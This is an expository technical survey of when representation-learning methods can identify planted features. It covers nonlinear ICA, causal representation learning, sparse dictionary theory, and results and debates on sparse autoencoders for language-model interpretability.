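*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) defines identifiability for a class of mixing functions together with a class of source distributions. Shrinking either class can remove false solutions. Linear ICA, for example, allows only invertible matrices as mixing functions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen restricted the mixing to conformal maps, which preserve angles, and found that the solution in two dimensions is unique up to a rotation.

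Gresele and colleagues propose a looser restriction. At every point, a small change in one source should move the data at right angles to a small change in any other source. In symbols, with J the matrix of partial derivatives of f,

|det J| = ‖∂f/∂s₁‖ × … × ‖∂f/∂sₙ‖

"Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?" argues that the effects of separate causes are rarely tuned to one another. In its example of several people talking in a room, the speakers did not choose their positions to suit each other or the microphones. This condition excludes a large class of false solutions, including many that come from the Darmois construction, but the paper does not prove that it excludes all of them.

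Such a restriction helps only if the generator satisfies it. In the example with x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, changing s₁ moves the data along (1, 0) and changing s₂ moves them along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so the restriction would rule out the planted sources.

### An observed auxiliary variable

In the Darmois argument, all data points are independent draws from a single distribution. If the distribution changes between situations, and the analyst can observe which situation each point comes from, the changes provide extra information.

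Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use an observed auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the time segment of a recording. They assume that the sources are independent once u is known, and that each source has a density of the form

p(sᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(sᵢ) exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)) / Zᵢ(u)

The functions Tᵢⱼ are the statistics of the source, the weights λᵢⱼ(u) determine how the distribution changes with u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each source has k statistics. A Gaussian source whose mean and variance both change with u has two, s and s².

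With n sources, the theorem requires nk + 1 distinct values of u, at which the weights differ in sufficiently varied ways. Ten Gaussian sources with changing means and variances would need 21 values. To see where this number comes from, take the case without noise and compare the log density of the same data point under two values of u. The mixing function and the Qᵢ do not depend on u, so they cancel in the subtraction. Only the statistics remain, multiplied by the differences in their weights. A rival solution has to produce the same difference, which gives one linear equation linking its statistics to the true ones. Comparing nk values of u with a common reference value gives nk equations, and together they imply

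T(s) = A T̃(s̃) + c

where s̃ and T̃ are the rival's sources and statistics, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The data thus determine the statistics up to a linear map.

Under mild smoothness conditions, A only reorders the sources if each source has at least two statistics, or a single statistic that both rises and falls, such as s². The data then determine the sources up to their order and a separate function of each. Gaussian sources are an exception when only their means change. With two such sources, each with variance 1, every value of u produces a round cloud of source values around a different centre. Rotating the sources moves the centres but keeps the clouds round, so the rotated sources fit equally well. If u instead changes the variances by different amounts, the clouds stretch along the source axes, so the axes can be identified.

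Khemakhem and colleagues tested their algorithm on five sources mixed by a neural network, using 40 time segments of 1,000 points each. Their version of the VAE reached an MCC on activations above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods failed to recover the sources. They also claimed in the published paper that the theorem covered discrete observations, but later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments suggest that it may still be true.

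The theorem applies only if the algorithm receives u. If a benchmark records a class label for every input but trains the algorithm on the activations alone, the theorem guarantees nothing about the result.

### Interventions on the sources

Many planted features depend on each other even when u is known. Causal representation learning handles such cases by letting the hidden variables cause one another. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) models each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. An unknown smooth, invertible function then mixes the variables into the data.

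The extra information comes from interventions. A perfect intervention cuts one variable off from its causes and draws it from a new distribution, without changing the mixing or the rest of the system. Each intervention produces a separate data set, and the analyst does not need to know which variable the intervention changed.

For two variables, one data set without interventions and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, unless the old and new distributions match each other in an unusual way. For any larger number, the theorem requires two different perfect interventions on every variable, and the analyst must know which two data sets come from interventions on the same variable. Ten variables would therefore take at least 20 data sets. The data then determine the causal graph and the variables, up to the order of the variables and an invertible function applied to each one.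 Further interventions cannot reduce this ambiguity.

The proof takes the ratio of the densities of two data sets that come from interventions on the same variable. The rest of the system is the same in both and cancels, so the ratio depends only on that variable. In any alternative solution, the ratio must also depend on only one variable, so that variable must be a function of the true one.

This argument works even if the interventions only shift the means of Gaussian variables, a case where an auxiliary variable did not rule out a rotation. Each intervention shifts one mean, which moves the distribution along one axis. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same shift would change both coordinates, so it could not be an intervention on just one of the rotated variables.

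Imperfect interventions, which leave a variable partly influenced by its causes, are generally not enough. With only these interventions, the analyst could replace the causally linked variables with the independent noise terms behind them and explain the data equally well.

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-variable case on 50 different generators. Models with the correct graph and the correct intervention targets came close to an MCC of 1, and the other models did not. In most cases, the correct model also assigned the highest likelihood to held-out data, so an analyst could usually have picked it without knowing the planted variables.

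### Pairs of texts

Intervening on the concepts behind ordinary text is hard, but collecting pairs of texts that differ in only some respects is easy. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the difference between a language model's activations for the two texts in each pair. One example pairs a pretty, pink, round, matte frame with an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. Three of the five concepts change, while the shape and the object stay the same.

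Text is a very nonlinear function of its concepts, but they assume that the model has already undone this, so that activations depend linearly on concepts. The difference between two activations is then

δ = A_V c_V

where c_V lists the changes in the concepts that can vary within a pair, and the columns of A_V are their directions. All other concepts cancel. The number of concepts that vary within pairs cannot exceed the number of dimensions, even if superposition lets the model represent more in total.

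If the autoencoder only has to reconstruct the differences, the data determine the changes up to an invertible linear map. Adding a limit on the average L0 leaves only their order and scale undetermined. Suppose half the pairs change only one concept and the other half change only another. Each difference needs one active latent with the true directions, but two if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. Joshi and colleagues prove that, if the pairs are varied enough, any map other than reordering and rescaling raises the average L0.

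For the pairs to be varied enough, those that leave a given concept unchanged must collectively change every other concept. If two concepts always change together, no pair can separate them. The concepts may otherwise be correlated, and a single pair may change all but one of them.

The theorem sets the limit on L0 to the true average number of changed concepts, which nobody knows for real text. The training procedure also replaces L0 with L1, because L0 is not differentiable. The guarantee therefore applies to an idealized version of the method.

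### When the assumptions fail

A real generator is unlikely to satisfy any of these assumptions exactly. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) measures how much is lost when one such assumption is violated. Earlier work had split each observation into three blocks and assumed that the blocks were independent once the hidden variables were known. The paper's counterexample is a chest X-ray. The hidden variable is the state of a patient's lung cancer, but the depth of the patient's breath also affects several regions of the image, so those regions remain dependent even when the state of the cancer is known.

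If the violation is small enough, the data still determine the hidden variables as a group, up to a smooth invertible map. Recovering the individual variables takes further assumptions, namely that they are independent and that their effects on the observations are sparse. For larger violations, the preprint gives a bound on the error:

ε ≤ (κP + κ̂P̂)/c

Here ε is the distance between the recovered variables and the nearest smooth invertible transformation of the true ones. P and P̂ bound the violation in the true and learned models, and κ and κ̂, which are at least 1, measure how much the method amplifies that violation. The constant c is large when different hidden states produce clearly different data.

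The bound applies to the hidden variables only as a group. Any smooth invertible map can mix them, so even an algorithm with ε = 0 could get a low MCC. Li and colleagues leave an approximate result for individual variables to future work.

### Networks that make the same predictions

A language model's training gives its activations a task, which is to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). The predictions then limit what the activations can be. Let f(x) be the model's final activation after text x, and let g(y) be a learned vector for each possible next token y. The model computes

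p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, y and y₀, is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose that another model, with f′ and g′, makes exactly the same predictions for every text. The log ratios must agree, so each token y gives a linear equation linking f(x) to f′(x). If the activations have d dimensions, d + 1 tokens with sufficiently varied vectors give enough equations to show that

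f(x) = A f′(x)

for a single matrix A that works for all texts. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) proved results of this kind for a broad family of predictors in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, had proved a similar theorem for models that score a pair of inputs by the dot product of their features.

The predictions cannot narrow this class any further. Suppose the final activation is (2, 1) and three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their scores are 2, 1 and 3. Changing the activation to (3, 1) and the token vectors to (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives the same scores. One matrix can make the corresponding change for every text, so the slanted axes give the same predictions as the original ones, and the theorem determines a space of activations but not its axes.

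Stronger assumptions can determine the axes. For example, Khemakhem and colleagues show that if the features are never negative and take every combination of non-negative values, the data determine them up to order and scale. A rotation by any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees would make some values negative. The final activations of ordinary language models can be negative, so they do not meet this condition.

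When a linear map relates f(x) to f′(x), any property that can be read from f(x) with a weighted sum and a threshold can also be read from f′(x) with different weights. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models whose token vectors are less varied. It shows that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have a given linear property or none of them do. These results apply to the final activations of models with identical predictions and do not directly cover the earlier layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

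### Black or white, mine or yours

A network trained on the board game Othello is an example of a system with two equivalent descriptions. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of legal moves, without showing it the board. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were wrong on about 2% of squares at best, while linear probes were wrong on more than 20%, so the network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

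Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were almost perfectly accurate.

Given whose turn it is, the two descriptions contain the same information. For an occupied square, let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

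m = ct

is 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Since t² = 1, the formula also works backwards, as c = mt. One could plant either c or m in a generator, along with t, and produce the same games.

Suppose the activations contain m and t along two separate directions. The four possible combinations form the corners of a square. The disc is black at the opposite corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white at the other two. No straight line separates black from white, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four corners right. A nonlinear classifier can multiply m by t and get all four. If the activations contained c and t instead, a linear probe could read the disc's color but not "mine".

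No linear map turns the black/white arrangement into the "mine"/"yours" arrangement. Linear probes can therefore show that this network's activations are arranged by "mine" and "yours", even though the two descriptions are equivalent accounts of the game. An experimenter who took black and white as the ground truth and scored only linear directions would have concluded that the network barely tracked the board.

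## Sparse dictionaries: when sparsity determines the features

An SAE normally receives only activations, without class labels, interventions or pairs of texts. It relies instead on the assumption that only a few features are active on each input. Mathematicians studied this assumption in work on dictionary learning long before SAEs existed, and they separated two questions. The first is whether, given the dictionary, each activation has only one sparse code, meaning a set of coefficients with few nonzero entries. The second is whether, when the dictionary is unknown, a different one could give equally sparse codes for the same data.

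### Two codes for one activation

Take four atoms in three dimensions, ignoring their lengths:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (1, 1, −1)

The activation (1, 1, 0) equals both d₁ + d₂ and d₃ + d₄. Both codes use two atoms with positive coefficients and reconstruct the activation exactly, so neither reconstruction error nor L0 distinguishes them.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. In the example, any three atoms are independent, but d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄ = 0, so the spark is 4. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k active atoms each. To see why, suppose that z and z′ are two such codes for the same activation. Then

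D(z − z′) = 0

where D is the matrix of atoms. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so it picks out a dependent set of at most 2k atoms, which the spark rules out. If the spark is 2k or less, one can take a dependent set and move half of its atoms to the other side of the equation, as in d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + d₄, and get an activation with two codes.

This condition covers every possible activation, which is more than an experimenter usually needs. Inputs with d₁ and d₂ active lie in one plane, and inputs with d₃ and d₄ active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, where the coefficients of d₁ and d₂ are equal. A program that draws coefficients from a continuous distribution will almost never produce a point on that line.

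Random directions have a high spark. In the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, any 100 of the 3,200 planted directions are linearly independent with probability 1, so the spark is 101 and codes with up to 50 active features are unique. The number of active features averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so it almost never exceeds 50.

A unique code is of little practical use if a wrong code fits almost as well. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore turn to a stronger condition from compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property. For atoms of length 1, it requires

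(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. When δ is small, very different codes give clearly different activations. Two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.9 show what goes wrong otherwise. Raising one coefficient by 1 and lowering the other by 1 moves the code by 1.41 but the activation by only 0.45, so δ is at least 0.9.

Checking this condition for every set of 40 atoms out of 4,096 would take more than 10⁹⁶ tests. Nelson and colleagues check only the sets formed by combining the atoms active on two inputs from the data. They also prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by an equally accurate one that activates different atoms on some inputs, so identifying the atoms does not always determine which of them are active.

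### From the data to the dictionary

Suppose now that the dictionary is unknown. If every input has one active feature, the data lie on lines, one for each planted direction. If every input has two, the data lie on planes. Three features in three dimensions give three planes if every pair occurs. The plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₁ and d₃ in the line through d₁, and the other two pairs of planes meet in the lines through d₂ and d₃.

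This argument works only if the analyst knows there are three features. With six atoms, the analyst could give each plane its own arbitrary pair of axes and still use two active atoms per input.

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that the same idea works for any number of features. If the planted dictionary has a spark above 2k and the data contain enough samples of enough different combinations of features, then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly with at most k active atoms per sample is the planted one, up to order and scale. The number of samples the theorem requires grows with the number of possible combinations. Choosing 20 active features out of 3,200 gives about 5 × 10⁵¹ combinations, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee at that scale, though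 far fewer samples may be enough.

Other results concern particular objectives. In *Dictionary Identification* (2010), Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass studied dictionaries that minimize the L1 norm of the codes while reconstructing the data exactly. They showed that a planted dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions, nearly perpendicular to each other, is a local minimum with high probability. The number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms. This result leaves open whether another dictionary has a lower L1 norm. In *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization* (2023), Jingzhou Hu and Kejun Huang proved a global result for dictionaries of this size, using an objective that minimizes the determinant of the dictionary. Under a condition on how widely the codes spread, the planted dictionary is the only global minimum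 of that objective, up to order and scale. SAE training does not minimize this determinant.

### Features that always appear together

The intersection argument fails when two features never appear apart. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and suppose that both are active on the same inputs, with positive coefficients c₁ and c₂. The atoms (2, −1) and (−1, 1) then describe the same activations, because

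c₁(1, 0) + c₂(0, 1) = (c₁ + c₂)(2, −1) + (c₁ + 2c₂)(−1, 1)

An activation of (3, 2) has the planted code (3, 2) and the new code (5, 7). Both new coefficients are positive whenever the planted ones are, so L0 is always 2 in both codes. Infinitely many other pairs of atoms would also work.

Sparsity therefore determines at most the plane that the two features span. If c₂ is always twice c₁, the data lie on a single line in that plane, so sparsity can't determine even the plane. If the coefficients vary independently and are not Gaussian, independent component analysis could still find the axes, but from the coefficients' distribution rather than their sparsity. An L1 penalty would also select some axes, though not necessarily the planted ones.

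Nelson and colleagues state conditions that exclude such cases. Let S and S′ be the sets of active features for two independently drawn inputs. For every feature i, it must be possible that i is the only feature in both sets. Geometrically, this means that two of the spaces filled by data meet in the line through that feature. For every pair of features i and j, it must also be possible that S contains i, S′ contains j, and the two sets share no features. The coefficients of the active features must also fill a region of positive volume, so they cannot always keep the same proportions.

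These requirements are easy to break. If "golden retriever" is active only when "dog" is, then any two inputs that share "golden retriever" also share "dog", so "golden retriever" is never the only feature they share. A feature that is active on every input breaks the condition for all the others. Features that never occur together do not break the condition.

### Extremely sparse features

The results so far do not involve an SAE's encoder, which must select the active atoms in one step. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses an SAE that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder and minimizes only the reconstruction error. The planted coefficients are independent, never negative, and each zero with probability S.

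If the overlapping planted directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, atoms equal to the planted directions minimize the loss, but the SAE's feature activations can still differ from the planted coefficients. In the paper's first example, the planted directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. They produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), which the SAE encodes as (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation exactly with two active features instead of three, though the paper calls the result feature shrinking and treats it as a failure. The two opposite features partly cancel, leaving only their difference in the activation, so no method that looks for sparse codes would return the planted values.

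The other example has three directions 120 degrees apart, with coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient gives a sparser code, (0.4, 0.2, 0), that reconstructs the activation exactly. The planted code is again not the sparsest one, but here the SAE makes a real mistake, because it returns (0.3, 0, 0), which does not reconstruct the activation.

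Neither problem arises when only one feature is active. The paper proves that as S approaches 1, an SAE with exactly one latent per planted feature has its optimum at the planted directions, and that this optimum is unique up to the order of the latents. The proof also assumes that no two planted directions have a positive cosine similarity.

Both assumptions are very restrictive. With 1,000 features and S = 0.99, ten features are active on average, and only about 0.04% of inputs have exactly one active feature. For 90% of the inputs with any active features to have exactly one, each feature would have to be active on only about one input in 5,000. An n-dimensional space can hold at most 2n directions if no two have a positive cosine. That allows 200 features in 100 dimensions, far fewer than the 3,200 that Korznikov and colleagues planted.

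### Spare latents and dead ends

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the same limit with separate encoder and decoder weights and possibly more latents than features. When features are extremely sparse, the reconstruction loss is approximately

Σᵢ mᵢ‖dᵢ − Wσ(Edᵢ)‖²

where σ is the SAE's activation function and mᵢ depends on how often and how strongly feature i is active. The loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every planted direction presented on its own. Tang and colleagues show that with spare latents, this can happen without the SAE recovering any planted feature.

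Two planted features and three latents are enough for an example. The features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with non-negative coefficients. The latents' atoms are w₁ = (0.71, 0.71), w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71) and w₃ = (0.71, −0.71). Each latent's activation is the dot product of the input with its atom, or zero if that is negative.

| Input | Latent activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71, 0, 0.71 | (1, 0) |
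| (0, 1) | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | (0, 1) |
| (3, 2) | 3.54, 0, 0.71 | (3, 2) |

The error is zero for every combination of the two features, although each atom is at least 45 degrees from both. This does not contradict the uniqueness result in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, which allows only as many latents as features.

The rotated solution uses two latents where the planted one would need one. A TopK SAE with k = 1 could not use it, and the L1 penalty for each feature that is active alone would be 1.41 instead of 1. The zero-loss solutions of Tang and colleagues thus have the same reconstruction error, but a strict enough sparsity limit can distinguish between some of them.

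Tang and colleagues' second result, which concerns training, is that the loss has partial minima, where a small change to only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower it. They prove that one exists for a wide range of patterns in which a latent responds to several features. For example, suppose an SAE with two latents and k = 1 is trained on two perpendicular features, and the first latent responds to both with an atom halfway between them. The second latent never has the largest activation, so it stays inactive and receives no gradient, and the loss is 1 instead of 0. They also relate these minima to hierarchical features. An SAE stuck at a partial minimum of this kind has missed the planted answer, since a solution with lower loss exists.

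The Linear Representation Bench, built to test the theory, plants 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active on 1% of inputs. The test trained SAEs with 16,000 latents and compared the planted directions with the encoder's weights, not with the atoms. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 84% to 85% of the features. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, but they averaged 2,787 and 1,572 active latents per input, while the generator activates about ten features. With that many active latents, sparsity hardly constrains the solution, so those two results are weak evidence about whether sparsity could determine the features.

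Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards directions known in advance. On the benchmark, it raised TopK's recovery from 84.9% to 87.6%, a gain of 27 features. The anchors there are planted directions, so the SAE is given some of the features it is meant to recover, which may account for the gain. On activations from the image model CLIP, the anchors were average activations for 30 of the 1,000 image classes, and the share of class averages that the SAE matched rose from 0% to 24%, far more than the 3% used as anchors. But one latent can match several classes in this score, so the SAE has not necessarily learned a separate feature for each.

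### A more identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not need extreme sparsity. It applies to two SAEs of the same size that satisfy the conditions on co-occurrence and coefficients, as well as the restricted isometry property on the combinations that occur. If both reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most ε, their atoms and codes agree up to order, sign and a discrepancy that shrinks to zero with ε. The theorem compares two trained SAEs, but the planted dictionary and its codes can take the place of one of them if they meet the same conditions. The other SAE must then be close to the planted dictionary and codes.

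Ordinary SAEs fall short of these conditions in several ways, so Nelson and colleagues change three parts of the TopK design:

- Latents can be negative, and the SAE keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values. An ordinary SAE needs two opposite atoms to represent a feature with positive and negative coefficients. They call this version AbsTopK, after earlier work that introduced it.
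- A penalty discourages overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together. It equals the average of (λ − 1)², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between those atoms. For two atoms with cosine similarity 0.9, it is 0.81.
- The encoder computes its code in five steps instead of one. Each step uses the previous code to correct the choice of active atoms.

They tested these changes on 4,096 planted features in 768 dimensions, with random directions and 40 features active at a time. They also trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Agreement in the table is the MCC on directions between the atoms of two training runs.

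| Design | Error, planted | Agreement, planted | Error, Pythia | Agreement, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.81 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.87 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.179 | 0.86 |
| With penalty and five steps | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 |

The planted data put TopK at a disadvantage because their coefficients are both positive and negative, and TopK has too few atoms to give every feature an opposite pair. Comparing AbsTopK with the full design is more informative. Two AbsTopK runs learned similar dictionaries, but only 49% of the latents active in either run were active in both. Keeping the learned dictionaries but replacing the encoder with a slower search for sparse codes raised this to 91%. So the one-step encoder was the main obstacle to agreement between runs, as the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues suggests. The overlap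 penalty made no difference here because random directions already overlap little. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions have an expected penalty of 79/768, or 0.103, and all four designs scored between 0.098 and 0.106.

This generator appears to satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the full design's near-zero error suggests that both runs found the planted dictionary. On Pythia, however, the full design had both the lowest error and the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure. Pythia's activations may also fail to satisfy the conditions, in which case a somewhat lower error would not necessarily make two SAEs agree more.

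### What language-model activations probably violate

There are good reasons to doubt that they do. The guarantee is strongest when the error is close to zero, but even the best SAE for Pythia left about 15% of the activations' squared length unexplained. Some of the unexplained part may be structure that no small set of directions can describe.

Extreme sparsity is also implausible. SAEs for language models typically have dozens or hundreds of active latents per input, and a word in a sentence has a grammatical role, a topic, a language and a position at once. If there are many times as many features as dimensions, as researchers who train very wide SAEs suppose, some pairs of feature directions must have positive cosine similarity.

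The independence assumption is no more likely to hold. Legal terms appear near other legal terms, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their independent features leave out correlations found in real networks. Correlated features can still meet the conditions of Nelson and colleagues, which require only that the right combinations sometimes occur. Those conditions fail when features form a strict hierarchy or are always active, and language has many categories that contain narrower ones. They also fail for a feature laid out on a circle, because its two coordinates trace a curve and fill no area.

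Nobody can test most of this directly because the true features of a language model are unknown. The theorems give conditions under which an SAE's decomposition would be unique, but they do not establish that a real model's activations have a unique decomposition.

### Four SAEs on the same data

Synthetic data can at least be built to meet the assumptions, and the experiment of Korznikov and colleagues comes close. Each planted feature activates independently of the others, with a positive coefficient drawn from a log-normal distribution. The SAEs have the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target L0 (20), so there are no spare latents.

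When the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly as BatchTopK, and these three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance.

The three are very unlikely to have found a different but equally good description of the data. The generator meets the conditions of Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem, so the data determine the planted directions. Given those directions, almost every activation has only one code with 50 or fewer active features. The planted codes also reconstruct the data perfectly with an average L0 of 20, the same average that BatchTopK was allowed. A dictionary that leaves a third of the variance unexplained at that L0 is a worse description of the data than the planted one.

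A defender of BatchTopK could reasonably answer that its encoder cannot find the planted codes. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the overlaps between directions add noise about half the size of a typical coefficient. If the encoder took the dot product of the input with each planted direction, dozens of the 3,180 inactive latents would get a higher value than a typical active one. The planted dictionary might therefore not have the lowest loss for an SAE with a one-step encoder.

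TopK's result weakens that defence, because TopK learned nearly all the planted directions with the same kind of encoder, number of latents and data. The cause must therefore lie in how the other designs choose their active latents, or in how that choice affects training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. An oracle dictionary with a trained encoder could show whether BatchTopK's loss favours other atoms or its training got stuck.

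The result is less clear-cut when the features have very unequal frequencies. When Korznikov and colleagues drew frequencies from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, TopK's lead was smaller, at 43% against 7% to 9%, and all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Equal explained variance does not make the dictionaries equivalent, because each leaves about 29% unexplained and they may miss different parts of the data.

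The frequencies also explain why the SAEs can miss so many features with little increase in loss. The SAEs recovered mainly the most frequent features. The most frequent 43% account for about 99% of all feature activations, and the most frequent 8% for about 55%. The rare features remain determined in principle, but training does little to recover them because representing them barely reduces the loss.

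Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where features are correlated and many belong to hierarchies. They measured recovery with MMCS.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | MMCS, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | MMCS, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
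| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At the same L0, TopK reconstructs the data and recovers the planted features best, so the other designs again gave worse descriptions of the data. Explained variance alone shows only part of the difference. TopK with 20 active latents explains about as much variance as BatchTopK or JumpReLU with 100, but its atoms are noticeably closer to the planted features.

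## Rotated features within a subspace

The simplest way for an SAE to score badly with a good dictionary is to return rotated features, with atoms that span the right plane but point 45 degrees away from the planted directions. In 2024, users of LessWrong, a forum where interpretability researchers often post early results, argued over whether the SAEs in one such experiment had failed.

### Two pairs of features

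*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tests a concern about the L1 penalty that Demian Till had raised shortly before. Till argued that when two features often occur together, an SAE can lower its penalty by using a single latent for the combination. The SAE might then learn latents for "green circle" and "red triangle" but none for any individual color or shape.

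Their generator has four features in two pairs, x₁ and x₂ (for example, two colors) and y₁ and y₂ (two shapes). Every input has exactly one feature from each pair, and the four combinations are equally common. The amplitude of an active feature is uniform between 0 and 1. The two amplitudes on an input are always equal in the first data set and independent in the second.

A small network first compresses the four values into two and learns to reconstruct the four from them:

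h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The SAE trains on h. Since x₁ and x₂ never occur together, the network can store them at opposite ends of one axis, and it stores y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of another. Up to rotation and scale, the planted directions are then

x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (−1, 0), y₁ = (0, 1), y₂ = (0, −1)

An input with x₁ at 0.6 and y₂ at 0.5 becomes the activation (0.6, −0.5).

Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs at each of 25 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength. On the first data set, most atoms pointed away from the planted axes. Of the five SAEs that the post shows in detail, only one found any planted features. On the second data set, nearly all the SAEs learned diagonal atoms, each halfway between an x feature and a y feature. A few runs found planted features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with diagonal atoms. Anders and colleagues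 call this a failure mode and attribute it to the L1 penalty.

Till had suggested penalizing the cosine similarity between atoms as a remedy. This did not help, because rotating a dictionary leaves the angles between its atoms unchanged. The planted directions and the diagonals both have two pairs of opposite atoms and four pairs at right angles, so they incur the same penalty. Penalizing the absolute similarity sometimes made things worse by trapping two atoms in the same direction. A trapped atom has absolute similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three, which sum to 1. To reach the empty direction, it would have to pass a point where all three are 0.71 and the sum is 2.12.

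### The exchange in the comments

One commenter called the result a success, arguing that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes and that the experimenters had picked one pair arbitrarily. The SAE receives only the activations, which contain no information about that choice. It had found four directions that describe the plane, and in the commenter's view nobody should expect it to find the original four.

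A second commenter thought the planted basis was the wrong one. In their view, the diagonals are the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) of both data sets and also allow smaller latent activations, so an SAE with an L1 penalty should find them.

Anders agreed that one could generate the data from another basis, since x₁ alone is half of (x₁ + y₁) plus half of (x₁ − y₁). He also conceded to the second commenter that the real features of the first data set were not the ones he had meant to plant. But he thought a different basis would be a problem in a language model. An SAE might learn "the word *the* in context A", "*the* in context B" and so on, and he did not know how to recover a feature for *the* from these, if the model has one.

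### Which side the numbers support

Comparing the penalty on each set of axes answers most of this. The second commenter did so for the first data set, but the other sums below are not in the post or the comments. They assume a penalty weak enough for near-perfect reconstruction. Either set of four atoms can reconstruct every activation exactly, so only sparsity can distinguish them.

If an activation's coordinates have absolute values a and b, its L1 on the planted axes is a + b. On the diagonals, the two active latents have the values (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2, so L1 is √2 times the larger of a and b. For the activation (0.6, −0.5), L1 is 1.1 on the planted axes and 0.85 on the diagonals.

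In the first data set a and b are equal and average 0.5, so the expected L1 is 1 on the planted axes and 0.707 on the diagonals. The diagonals also need only one active latent per input instead of two. A generator with four mutually exclusive features along the diagonals, each active on a quarter of inputs with an amplitude uniform between 0 and 1.41, would produce exactly the same data. The commenters are therefore right about this data set, since the data don't determine the planted basis, and by any ordinary measure of sparsity it is the worse description.

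Even so, the SAEs did not do well on it. Till pointed out in the comments that perfectly diagonal atoms minimize the loss at any penalty strength, and that very few of the SAEs came close. Anders was also surprised and had no explanation.

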